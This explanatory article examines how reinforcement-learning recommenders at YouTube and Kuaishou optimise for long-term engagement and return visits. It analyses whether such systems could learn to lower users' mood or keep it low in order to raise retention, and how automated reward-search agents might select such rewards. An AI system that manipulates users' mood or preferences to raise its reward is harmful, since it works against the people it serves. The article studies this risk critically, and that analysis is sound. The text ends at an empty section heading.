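# Reinforcement learning for user retention in recommender systems and the incentive to keep users in low mood

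## Ranking for the next click and ranking for return visits

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as short videos, posts, songs, news stories or products, to show a person and in what order, from a collection too large to browse. The research systems of the 1990s predicted how a user would rate an item, while current ones learn mostly from behavior, such as playing a video to the end or scrolling past it. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the general task as defining a function that gives each item a value for each user, then showing the items with the highest values. That value may reflect what the item is worth to the user, to the company, or to both.

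Some large platforms now train recommenders with reward functions based on use over many visits, or on how soon people return, rather than on the next click alone. Suppose a woman opens a video app on a bad evening, and people in her state scroll for longer than they otherwise would or reopen the app sooner. A system trained on total use would then score higher if her mood stayed low. The score would be the same whether the videos had caused her mood or the system had merely passed over ones that might have lifted it. Whether low mood does prolong use and whether any deployed system has learned to act on this are separate questions, and the evidence on each comes from different sources.

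### How a feed is made

Platforms assemble a feed in stages. Moderation removes items that break the rules. A fast, rough search then picks out candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand from a pool of up to billions (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). A slower model scores each candidate, the system sorts them by score, and a final pass reorders the list so that, for instance, five videos from one account do not appear in a row.

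Most of the personalization happens in the scoring. A model predicts how likely the user is to respond in each of several ways, and the platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The code that X (2026) released for its For You feed works like this. A neural network predicts the chance of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering and blocking the author, and the final score is

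score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

with negative weights on blocking, muting and reporting. The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and another has 25% and 0.2%. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the first post wins by 0.30 to 0.27. If the two count equally, it loses by 0.12 to 0.252.

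Ranking of this kind is myopic because it orders items by predicted immediate response, with no term for what the user does an hour or a week later. However, *Recommended Selves* (2026) repeats Thorburn, Bengani and Stray's observation that no real platform optimizes for engagement (clicks, likes, watch time and similar actions) alone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports from a workshop with staff of seven platforms that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms.

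A myopic ranking formula can also serve a long-run aim, because people choose its weights. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a platform may be said to maximize something: the goals of the company or a team, such as the number of people who use the app each day; team targets measured over six to twelve months against a group of users who did not get the new features; the measures in the one- or two-week tests that decide on a launch; and the quantities inside the ranking formula. A platform can therefore optimize for retention as a company goal even if its ranking formula does not. The levels also influence each other. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that repeated training, retraining and tuning can push even a short-sighted recommender towards long-run strategies that are profitable for the company, although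 no part of the software calculates long-run effects.

### Rewards that arrive later

Reinforcement learning includes later consequences in the training goal. It is the branch of machine learning that deals with series of choices in which each choice affects the situation for the next. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) lists the formal parts as states, actions, a reward function and a transition function. In a feed, the state is the information the system has about the user at that moment, such as the last videos watched, the hour and the user's age. The action is the choice of what to show, or a setting of the weights in the ranking formula. The reward is a number the system receives afterwards, such as the minutes watched. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Because it describes how a person reacts, nobody can write it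 down in advance, so the system has to learn from experience. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns each state into an action.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0 everything after the first term vanishes and the objective is myopic. With γ above 0, the long-term value of showing an item is the whole discounted sum that the policy can expect to collect after showing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) accordingly calls the non-myopic kind "long-term value" systems.

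The time horizon of such a system depends on γ and on what counts as a step. If each step is one session, meaning one visit to the app, and γ is 0.95, the weights 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. One extra minute in this session and every later one then counts as much as twenty extra minutes in this session alone, so engineers call this an effective horizon of about twenty sessions. Sessions beyond the horizon still count, because the weight falls gradually, to 36% of full weight for the twentieth session from now and about 5% for the sixtieth. Twenty sessions take four days for someone who opens the app five times a day and nearly three weeks for someone who opens it once a day.

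*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) uses a discount factor of 0.95 for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The discount applies only between sessions, and the factor stays at 1 within a session. If the discount applied at every request for more videos, a session of fifty requests would cut the weight of the next session to about 8%.

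In a second invented example, video A keeps a user for 12 minutes now and leaves later sessions at 10 minutes each, while video B keeps the same user for 10 minutes now but lengthens later sessions to 11. Myopic ranking picks A. At γ = 0.95 the later weights add up to 19, so A is worth 12 + 190 = 202 and B is worth 10 + 209 = 219, and the long-horizon policy picks B. The calculation doesn't account for why the later sessions run longer, which could be because the user has started a series on carpentry or because they feel too low to put the phone down.

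### Logs and randomized tests

Companies have good reason not to deploy a half-trained policy, so they train largely on logs of what an earlier policy showed and what users then did. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls a method off-policy when it evaluates one policy on data that a different policy produced. If the log is also fixed, the learner cannot try anything that the old policy didn't. For example, if the old policy never showed anyone two weeks of gloomy videos, the log contains no outcomes from which to learn what doing so would bring in.

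Logged data can also be misleading. If the old policy showed sad clips mainly to people who were already low, based on a signal that the new learner doesn't receive, then whatever low people tend to do next would look like an effect of the clips. Ordinary logs don't record mood, only possible traces of it, such as late hours, slower scrolling, and certain song choices.

The standard way to check a new policy is a randomized A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to the new policy or the old one and compares the averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the policy. Stray and colleagues report that companies usually try a policy on logged data first, then run A/B tests on small groups of users. Such a test can show that a policy brings people back more often, but not why, unless someone also asks the users how they feel. A launch test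 of one or two weeks may also miss an effect that takes months to develop.

### Why companies count return visits

A session runs from opening the app to leaving it; *RecoMind* (2025) defines it as a series of interactions that follow closely on one another. Returning time is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Retention is the share of users who come back within a stated time; Cai and colleagues track it at one day and at seven. Cunningham and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any measure of a user's active choice to use the platform. Daily active users (DAU) is the number of different people who use a service on a given day, so it rises when new users arrive or existing users skip fewer days. Churn is when a user leaves permanently, or for so long that the company treats the user as lost. In the first days of an absence, a company cannot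 tell churn from a long returning time.

Platforms have a commercial motive to retain users. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a platform is funded by advertising, more users spending more time bring in more revenue and more data for targeting ads. A subscription service needs its customers to stay subscribed. Cai and colleagues call DAU the core value of a short-video app.

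A serious argument for ranking for return visits is that it ought to penalise clickbait, which attracts clicks but may drive users away. Carroll and colleagues list reducing clickbait among the original reasons for adopting long-term metrics. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of user satisfaction, and Moehring and colleagues list it among the less ambiguous signals a platform has. The worry about low mood is that retention may not reflect satisfaction for at least some people some of the time, because they may come back without having got anything they value.

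Retention is hard to train on directly because it is measured late and depends on a whole evening's videos, which makes it difficult to attribute to any one of them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from engineers at Pinterest, instead uses signals that are available earlier and in greater numbers, while the Kuaishou team turned to reinforcement learning because it can handle delayed rewards. The choice of measure matters for mood because a low evening might lengthen tonight's session but also delay the next one. Objectives based on total watch time and on short return times could then conflict for the same user.

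### Mood, preference and diagnosis

Low mood here means a temporary state of sadness or flatness, which may lift by the next morning. A preference is a more lasting liking. Someone who loves sad ballads can play them when happy, and a recommender that suggests them is satisfying that preference. Clinical depression is a diagnosis that a clinician makes from a group of symptoms that persist for weeks. Heavy use among people with this diagnosis does not show how a temporary low mood affects anyone else's use.

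The distinction matters because much of the theory of recommenders that change their users concerns preferences and opinions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), for example, considers whether a system might shift a user's opinions to raise long-term engagement. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* includes mood among the things a designer influences, knowingly or not, by choosing a policy. Carroll and colleagues, following earlier work by Farquhar and others, count moods as part of a person's "delicate state", the parts that one would not want a system to have an incentive to change.

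Results about preferences do not automatically apply to mood, because the two change at different speeds. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses shortening the horizon as one remedy, on the theory that a user's tastes change too slowly for the change to show up within it. But mood can change within a single session, so a horizon that is too short to capture a change in taste may still be long enough for the system to earn more reward by changing the user's mood.

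### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

For a recommender to produce or prolong low mood because doing so pays, four conditions have to hold together.

1. The feed changes mood. It makes people feel worse, or keeps them low when a different feed would have helped. Experiments that assign people to different feeds bear on this.
2. Mood changes later use, and low mood raises it. Studies that measure how people feel and then how long they scroll, or when they return, bear on this. If low users tend to close the app and stay away, the incentive runs the other way.
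3. The objective counts that later use. The companies' engineering papers are the main source, together with internal documents that have come out through courts and regulators.
4. The learner can find the strategy and apply it. The state has to carry some trace of mood, the data have to contain enough examples, and the available actions have to make a difference. Simulations can show that a type of algorithm is capable of this. That a deployed system has done it, only evidence from that system can show.

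Formal analysis starts from assumptions about users and derives the policy that scores best under them. It matters which moods are compared, because a user who scrolls more when low than when indifferent might scroll even more after finding something she loves. Long-run platform experiments instead test whether changes that raise retention also raise what users say they value.

The word "incentive" has a looser and a stricter use. Carroll and colleagues say, informally, that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. A common formal tool, the causal influence diagram, is a graph of decisions, facts about the world and payoffs. It shows an incentive wherever a path runs from the system's action through some feature of the user to the reward. Mood would meet this condition whether low mood increased use or reduced it. The question about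 low mood requires the stricter sense, in which the best-scoring policy lowers a user's mood or leaves it low.

A system with an incentive to keep users in low mood may never act on it. Carroll and colleagues note that it may have too little data, training or model capacity, or that its search may settle on a merely passable strategy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) warns that an incentive can also have no effect until engineers change the learning method. Conversely, harm does not prove that a system has an incentive to cause it. A feed that optimizes only for the next click could depress people as a by-product of showing them enraging posts, and a longer horizon might then correct this.

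Intention belongs to the people who build and run the system. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* describes a shop's recommender that learns to shift customers' tastes at their expense although nobody meant it to, and distinguishes this from deliberate manipulation by a company or individual. Memos and testimony can reveal what the builders wanted. They are weaker evidence of what a policy learned, since engineers may fail to build the compulsive feed they wanted or produce one while trying to build a satisfying feed. Carroll and colleagues do speak of a system's own "intent", meaning that its behaviour results from some process of planning towards an objective, but they insist that this usage does not change the designers' responsibility.

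## What YouTube has published about its long-horizon recommenders

Since 2018, Google engineers have published papers on reinforcement learning at YouTube. These papers are the main public evidence on whether YouTube's training goals count later use, which is the third of the four conditions. They also give some idea of what the learner could find out about users. They have the usual limits of company papers: the authors chose which tests to publish and mostly reported percentage changes without the underlying totals, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

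### A policy that chooses among millions of videos

The earliest of these systems finds candidate videos, which is the first stage of assembling a feed. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) adapts REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that makes a choice more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The resulting model is one of many candidate generators at YouTube. A separate ranking model decides which candidates appear on the home page or in the panel beside a video.

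The state is a list of numbers that a neural network updates with each video the user responds to, along with the page, the device and the time. The action is a choice from millions of videos, and the policy assigns each one a probability. The immediate reward reflects several user activities, which Chen and colleagues do not list in full, and a video the user does not click gets zero reward. Training adds up the rewards over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours.

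If a user opens the app at 8 p.m., that window closes between midnight and 6 a.m. It can include several sessions in one evening, but rarely a return the next day. If low mood made the user watch for longer that night and then stay away for two days, the policy would be rewarded for the extra viewing but not penalised for the absence.

Most of the technical work deals with bias in the logs. In one simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst item most often and the best one least. A learner that doesn't correct for this gives each item a share proportional to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. The best item (10 × 1) then gets the same share as the worst (1 × 10), about 4.5%, and the items in the middle get the largest shares. Chen and colleagues correct for the bias by weighting each logged example by the new policy's probability of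 making that choice divided by the old policy's. With these weights, the learner settles on the best item.

The correction is only partial. An exact version would also multiply in the ratios for every later choice in the user's history, but that product varies so widely that Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current choice. The later rewards in the calculation are therefore those that followed under the old policies. The researchers also cap the ratio at e³, about 20, because a rare choice that happened to precede a high reward could otherwise dominate training. With these limits, it would be hard to learn a plan that increases reward only if many choices in a row depart from past practice, such as two weeks of gloomy videos.

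A second correction, the "top-K" of the title, accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once. The ordinary method puts nearly all the probability on the single best video. The corrected method multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's current probability and K is roughly the number of videos to pick. With K at 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video with almost no probability and about 0.56 for one that already has 20%. Training therefore raises a good video's probability until the video is likely to appear, then leaves room for others.

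Chen and colleagues tested the changes one after another on live traffic, mainly measuring ViewTime, the time users spend watching videos. The first correction produced no statistically significant change in ViewTime, but users watched 0.53% more videos, which the team took as a sign of more enjoyment. The top-K correction raised ViewTime by 0.85% while users watched 0.16% fewer videos, so the average view ran about 1% longer. The team counted both results as improvements, although the number of videos watched rose in one and fell in the other. It's hard to say what either result meant for users without asking them. Rawat points out that the gains can't be added together, because each new version became the baseline for the next test.

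The old and new models had the same reward function in all of these tests, so the 0.85% measures the benefit of handling the logs and the page better, not the effect of using a 4-to-10-hour horizon instead of ranking for the next click.

### SlateQ and the value of a page

About half a year after Chen and colleagues first posted their paper, another team at Google compared long-horizon ranking with myopic ranking more directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called SlateQ, where a slate is the set of items a user sees together. The state combines fairly fixed facts about the user, such as demographics and declared interests, with the time of day and a summary of past recommendations and the user's responses. The reward is the user's degree of engagement with the item they choose, such as the time spent on it.

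The action is a whole slate, and this makes the problem very large. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten videos from a thousand, far too many to learn a value for each. SlateQ avoids this by assuming that the user picks at most one item from the slate, and that the reward and everything afterwards depend only on that item. The long-term value of the slate is then an average of the values of its items, weighted by the chance that the user picks each:

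value of slate = P(item₁) × value(item₁) + P(item₂) × value(item₂) + …

Picking nothing always counts as one of the items. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user picks video A with probability 0.6, video B with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.2, and that the long-term values of these choices are 10, 30 and 5. The slate is then worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.2 × 30) + (0.2 × 5) = 13. B contributes as much as A, although the user picks it a third as often, because more viewing tends to follow B.

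The system learns item values from a training label that combines immediate engagement with the discounted value the model predicts for the next slate. That predicted value includes a prediction about the slate after it, so the label covers more than one step ahead. The discount depends on elapsed time, so the same next visit is worth more if it comes sooner. Ie and colleagues also cap each user's trajectory, the recorded sequence of slates and responses, at a fixed number of days.

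The live test used SARSA, a method that estimates how much each item is worth if the existing policy makes all the later choices. Picking the items with the highest estimates improves on the existing policy by one step. Repeated training can add further steps, but a single step does not plan a long sequence of recommendations.

After trials on simulated users, Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on YouTube's home page for three weeks against the myopic model then in production, and they report a significant increase in engagement. Of the YouTube tests described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a longer horizon. It supports the premise that today's recommendation affects later use enough for a learning algorithm to exploit the effect. The test didn't measure well-being, so it can't show whether engagement rose because videos matched users' interests better or for a less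 desirable reason.

### How YouTube measures satisfaction

Both teams write about satisfaction, but Chen and colleagues mean something that clicks or watch time can indicate. In later work, researchers ask users directly. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues argue in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021) that a policy trained only on engagement will learn to produce only engagement, and that what people do can differ from what they say they want. Their revised version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), has the same main results. They don't name the platform in either version, but the team works at Google and builds on the REINFORCE recommender, and YouTube later adopted a similar metric for its ranking.

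The measure starts with a survey in which the platform picks a video from a user's recent history and asks the user to rate how satisfying it was from 1 to 5. In an analysis of more than two million answers, people who gave higher ratings had typically watched more of the video, but people who had watched the same proportion often gave quite different ratings, so the survey adds information that the proportion watched doesn't provide.

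Only about 2% of users who receive a survey respond, and there is roughly one answer for every few thousand engagement signals. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore train a second part of the network to predict the answer each user would have given about each video. This part estimates the probability of a 4 or a 5, which user studies had shown to mean satisfaction. Most real answers are high, possibly because people prefer to rate videos they liked. The team therefore gives low answers three to five times the weight in training, then adjusts the predictions back to the true proportions.

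The reward for a video is the engagement with it multiplied by the predicted probability of satisfaction. In the version that worked best, the reward is zero if that probability is below 0.75. For example, 10 minutes at a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 9, while 12 minutes at 0.7 gives zero instead of the 8.4 it would give without the cutoff.

The team tested this reward for over a month against the REINFORCE recommender with an engagement-only reward. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfied engagement fell by 0.93%. A separate model, also trained to predict survey answers, estimated satisfaction for both figures. In the actual survey answers, top ratings rose by 0.48% and ratings of 1 or 2 fell by 1.89%. Dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals, where a user tells the system to remove a video, fell by 3.03%, although neither was part of the satisfaction model. This is fairly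 good evidence that a long-horizon recommender can give people more videos they rate well.

The survey covers only a single video, so a high rating doesn't show that the person felt better for having watched it. Someone who spends a miserable evening on sad songs may give every one of them a 5, and the survey wouldn't record how the evening went or how they felt afterwards.

How much this reward would discourage keeping users in a low mood depends on how that mood affects their ratings. Suppose low mood lengthens viewing by 20%. If every video stays above the 0.75 cutoff, the total reward still rises as long as predicted satisfaction falls by less than a sixth. If low mood makes users harder to please and pushes many videos below the cutoff, the reward could drop sharply, and the policy would get more reward by avoiding low mood.

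One of the team's offline results makes the second case at least possible. The user state alone, which includes viewing history, time of day and device, predicted survey answers as accurately as all the information about the video did. Ratings evidently depend a good deal on who is answering and when. Mood could explain some of that, but so, equally, could some people's habit of rating everything generously, and Christakopoulou and colleagues do not try to separate the two.

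### The Learned Ranking Function

YouTube's later system works at the ranking stage, where it has more direct control over what people see. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small neural network, with roughly ten thousand parameters, that replaced a hand-built formula for combining predictions. YouTube launched it first on the Watch page, which shows suggestions alongside the current video, and later on the Home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos.

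The state is the user and a set of candidate videos, and the action is the order in which to show them. The inputs include other models' predictions of how the user will respond to each video, context such as demographics, and features of the video such as its topic. The main reward is satisfaction with the videos the user watches. The measure of satisfaction is similar to the one Christakopoulou and colleagues used in their live test, so it combines engagement with predicted survey answers.

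Wu and colleagues picture the user going down the list one video at a time. At each video the user clicks, gives up on the list, or moves on to the next. Earlier methods typically assumed that giving up was worth nothing, but someone who ignores the suggestions on the Watch page may well go to the Home page or search for something else. The system therefore predicts two quantities: the future reward if the user clicks a given video, and the future reward if the user abandons the list. The difference between them is the "lift" of the video. Wu and colleagues prove that, if their picture of the user is right and there is only one objective, the best order is by

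score = p_clk / (p_clk + p_abd) × lift

where p_clk is the probability that the user clicks the video on reaching it, and p_abd the probability that the user gives up there. The fraction penalizes videos that drive people away before they reach the rest of the list.

Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 2% chance of making the user give up, and a lift of 5. Video B has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the user give up, and a lift of 7. A scores about 4.2 and B scores about 3.5, so A goes first. The full calculation gives the same order. Showing A first brings an expected lift of 1.116, which is 0.5 from A plus 0.88 × 0.7 from B, where 0.88 is the chance that the user gets as far as B. Showing B first brings 1.1. Multiplying lift by the chance of a click, a simpler rule, would have put B first.

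The first version to go live used that simpler rule. It beat the old formula, which engineers had tuned with an automated search, by 0.21% on the main satisfaction metric (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). Adding the full fraction raised that metric by a further 0.66% (0.60 to 0.72). Although the metric's name includes "long-term", these tests ran for only weeks.

In another test, the team set the value of abandonment to zero. The reward from suggestions on the Watch page rose by 0.2%, but the total for all of YouTube fell by 0.46%. Without the lift calculation, the Watch page had gained partly by taking viewing from other parts of the service. However, the calculation counts only viewing on YouTube, so if the user would otherwise have gone to bed or phoned a friend, that alternative is valued only for the YouTube viewing that comes later.

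Lift removes the credit for finding users in a low mood, but not for putting them in one or keeping them there. If a user is already in a low mood and will watch for hours whatever the list contains, most of that viewing is counted in the abandonment value, and no video gets credit for it. But if a particular video lowers her mood and she then watches for longer, the extra viewing counts toward that video's lift.

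In practice the separation is imperfect. The system learns the value of abandonment from lists that users abandoned, and lift from videos that users clicked. People who click a gloomy video at one in the morning may differ from people who leave at that hour in ways that the inputs don't capture, and the video would then get credit for viewing that would have happened anyway. YouTube occasionally promotes a random candidate to the top of the list, which gives cleaner data. But Wu and colleagues' offline check of those cases compares predicted lift only with the immediate reward, so it can't confirm the part of the prediction about later viewing.

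The system also has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues do not name. It aims to maximize satisfaction while keeping each of these above a set level. One change to the model's design shifted a secondary measure by 13.15% with fixed weights, but by 1.46% after the team made the weights adjust automatically. Mathematically, YouTube could add a well-being measure as another constraint if it had a signal to train on.

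### Language models that propose rewards

People decide what the reward should be in the systems above, but YouTube has begun to automate part of that work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini language models that propose changes to the Watch page's ranking model, write the code and manage the tests. The ranking model learns from a reward based on interactions within sessions. The agents look for the version of the model, including its reward, that does best on "north star" business metrics, which the paper does not identify.

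An agent that designs rewards first queries the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then edits the reward code, and the system trains a model with the new reward. Before a live test, the system compares candidates on a proxy measure, such as how well the model's scores predict long watches. Wang and colleagues mention correlation with retention as another possible proxy. A second agent picks the most promising candidates and tests them on real users. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results at the end.

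The agents found a reward with a new signal for whether the user is "actively engaging" with content. This reward raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for the page by 0.17%. Another agent-led search adjusted four settings of the reward, which raised the same metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' conventional launches on the YouTube-wide metric.

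This arrangement automates the repeated tuning that worries Carroll and colleagues. The ranking model may count only what happens within a session, but the outer search favours rewards that do well on business metrics over days or weeks. If a candidate reward kept some users in low mood and this made them come back more often, the search could select it even if no person or agent had considered mood. The agents can also run on the order of a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers, so this has more chances to happen by accident. But if low mood mostly leads to passive viewing, a reward for active engagement might work against low mood. Wang and colleagues publish only the outline of the formula and report no test that would show which effect it has.

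*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes a large model at YouTube that predicts clicks, saves and dismissals. Its output becomes part of the state for a reinforcement-learning policy whose actions extend beyond ranking. The paper's example is deciding whether to send a notification. A notification can reach people while they are away, whereas ranking can influence when they return only through what they saw on their last visit.

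### Mood and slow effects

None of the inputs these teams describe measures mood. A neural network could still combine time of day and recent viewing history into a signal that tracks mood, without anyone labelling it that way. The papers contain no test of whether this happens.

The models also leave out how videos that people scroll past could affect their mood. Chen and colleagues assume that videos with no reward do not change the user's state, because people probably didn't notice them. Ie and colleagues and Wu and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the item the user picks. But a person who scrolls past twenty alarming thumbnails without clicking any may still feel worse. These systems could not trace that effect to the particular thumbnails, so it would be equally hard for them to learn to cause it or to avoid it.

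Slow effects pose a different problem because the Learned Ranking Function trains on trajectories from the past few days and adds up the rewards observed in them. Suppose a certain mix of videos lowers someone's mood a little each day, and she starts watching more only after three weeks. No trajectory of a few days contains both the cause and the result. By the time her viewing has risen, she watches a lot whatever the system shows her, so the increase goes into her abandonment value and not into the lift of the videos that caused it. The system has the same problem with slow harms, such as when a user grows tired of the app over several months and leaves. This training is therefore much better suited to learning about moods that change within an evening or a few days than about a gradual decline.

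The live tests could detect somewhat slower effects, but only as averages over everyone in the test. A gain of 0.21% could mean that nearly all users were slightly more satisfied, or that satisfaction rose by about 4% among 5% of users who started from an average level and didn't change for the rest. The published results don't break the gains down by type of user, so they can't show whether users who were already in a low mood accounted for a disproportionate share.

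## What Kuaishou and others have published about training for return visits

YouTube's published reward functions count what people watch, so a quick return raises the reward only through the viewing that follows. Engineers at Kuaishou included the time between visits directly in the training objective. Cai and colleagues call their system RLUR, for Reinforcement Learning for User Retention, and report that Kuaishou has fully launched it in its app. RLUR clearly meets the third condition because its objective counts later use.

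### How RLUR works

Each time the app requests more videos, RLUR reads the state, which includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past behaviour, the videos from the previous three requests with the user's response to each, and features of the candidate videos. It then chooses eight numbers between 0 and 4.

These numbers are weights in a ranking formula. For each candidate video, other models first predict the user's watch time and the chances of a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to a personal page. The app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. Platforms commonly find such weights with an automated search, but RLUR picks new ones at every request.

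The main training goal is to make this sum as small as possible:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the returning time after the current session, T₂ the returning time after the next one, and so on, with γ at 0.95. If every gap lasts eight hours, the sum is 8 × 20 = 160 hours. Cutting half an hour from the next gap alone brings it down to 159.5, and cutting half an hour from every gap brings it down to 150. The objective therefore favours a lasting habit of coming back sooner over a single early return.

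A neural network called a critic estimates this sum for any state and any choice of weights. Like SlateQ, it learns from labels that include its own prediction for the next step. Because the discount applies only between sessions, the time until the user returns counts in full towards the estimate for every request in a session, including the early ones. The policy then shifts towards weights with lower estimates.

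Because returning times are known only hours or days later, Cai and colleagues add a second critic for quicker feedback. It estimates the sum of future watch time in seconds, the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, and a bonus for unfamiliar viewing histories that encourages the policy to explore. They justify this by saying that feedback and returning time are positively correlated. They presumably mean that people who watch more come back sooner, since otherwise the second critic would work against the first. Both critics have a weight of 1 in training the policy.

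Return times also depend on many things a recommender doesn't control, such as weekends, news and personal habit. Cai and colleagues train separate policies for highly active and less active users, so that the first group's short gaps between visits do not dominate. They also divide each gap by a predicted one and cap the result at 3. The prediction is the 60th percentile of gap lengths multiplied by the estimated probability that the user will stay away longer than that.

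Suppose, for illustration, that length is 10 hours. A frequent user with an 80% chance of returning sooner has a predicted gap of 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours. The penalty is then 0.5 if the user returns after one hour, 2 after four hours, and 3 after six hours or more. An occasional user with a 20% chance of returning sooner has a predicted gap of 8 hours, so the penalty reaches its cap of 3 after 24 hours.

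The last adjustment discourages large departures from the policy that produced the training data. Like YouTube's capped corrections, it makes training more stable but makes it harder to learn a strategy very different from past practice.

### The tests of RLUR

Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR in a simulator they built from a public dataset of Kuaishou users. The simulator predicts how a user will respond to videos, when she will leave the session and on which of the next ten days she will return. In a version of RLUR that learned only from returning times, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 shortened simulated users' average returning time from 2.001 to 1.961 days and raised next-day retention from 0.596 to 0.601.

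The version with γ at 0 still counted the next return, so it was not myopic in the usual sense. The comparison therefore shows the effect of also counting later returns, which shortened the return time by about an hour. The other techniques together did more, bringing the full system to a return time of 1.892 days and a retention rate of 0.618.

Cai and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later system, reports a spread of ±0.114 days for RLUR across five random seeds in a related simulator. That simulator was probably noisier because it deliberately varied users' habits, but a difference of 0.04 days is still weak evidence that the longer horizon helps.

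The live test randomly divided Kuaishou users between RLUR and the Cross Entropy Method, a search procedure that tries many sets of ranking weights and moves towards those that score best. After 100 days, users with RLUR opened the app 0.450% more often. Daily active users were up 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. The team considers retention gains of 0.01% statistically significant on a platform of this size. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 0.450% is one extra visit about every six weeks.

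The advantage grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply over the next 20, so a launch test of one or two weeks would have missed most of it. Cai and colleagues do not explain the late jump.

This is good evidence that RLUR brings people back more often than the system it replaced. It is weaker evidence that the objective caused the gain, because RLUR also used a different algorithm and chose new weights at each request, and the paper doesn't state what the baseline search was designed to maximize. YouTube's SlateQ test better isolates the effect of the horizon. The Kuaishou test included no survey, so it can't show whether the extra visits left users more satisfied.

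### What RLUR could learn to do with mood

Cai and colleagues do not discuss mood, and what follows is an inference from their design.

RLUR applies its weights to all the candidate videos at once, so it can't single out a sad one to promote, but it can favour the kind of video that holds a given user's attention. Suppose a gloomy clip scores 0.8 for predicted watch time and 0.1 for likes, while a funny one scores 0.6 and 0.4. With a weight of 3 on watch time and 1 on likes, the gloomy clip ranks higher, with 2.5 to the funny clip's 2.2. With the weights reversed, it ranks lower, with 1.1 to 1.8. If users with a certain recent history came back sooner when watch time counted for more, RLUR could learn to raise that weight for them. Gloomy clips would then rise along with everything else those users watch for long but seldom like.

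RLUR has some of what it would need to learn this. The last three requests cover eighteen videos and the user's responses, which might partly reflect how she feels. RLUR also draws its weights at random around the policy's preferred values, so similar users get somewhat different rankings and the data show what each ranking led to. Eight weights are far easier to learn about than millions of videos, although using only these weights rules out any strategy that the eight predictions can't express.

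Dividing the actual gap between visits by the predicted gap probably weakens the incentive to keep users in low mood. Suppose a user tends to return after two hours when her mood is low and after eight when it is better. If the prediction model accounts for her mood and predicts both gaps correctly, the ratio is 1 in either case. The policy is then rewarded only when she returns sooner than predicted, not for moving her into a state in which quick returns are normal. How far this holds depends on the prediction model's inputs, which the paper doesn't list. If they covered only a user's long-run habits, the effect of a passing mood would remain in the reward.

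Unfortunately, the cap also limits the penalty for a long absence. For the frequent user in the example above, a night's sleep and a fortnight away both incur a penalty of 3. The discount doesn't correct for this, because it is applied per session rather than per day, so a visit after a fortnight has the same weight as one the next morning. The second critic seems to use the same discounts. If so, it doesn't account for the watch time lost during the fortnight either, and a ranking that made people watch longer tonight and then stay away for days would be penalized very little for the absence.

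The two critics can have unequal influence even with equal weights, because one counts seconds of watching and the other counts gaps between visits, each penalized by at most 3. Without rescaling, an extra minute of viewing would add 60 and outweigh almost any change in one returning time. Cai and colleagues may have rescaled the numbers, but they don't mention it. If they didn't, RLUR's incentive to keep users in low mood would depend mainly on whether low mood lengthens viewing, and less on whether it brings people back sooner.

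### Related systems at Kuaishou, Pinterest and Spotify

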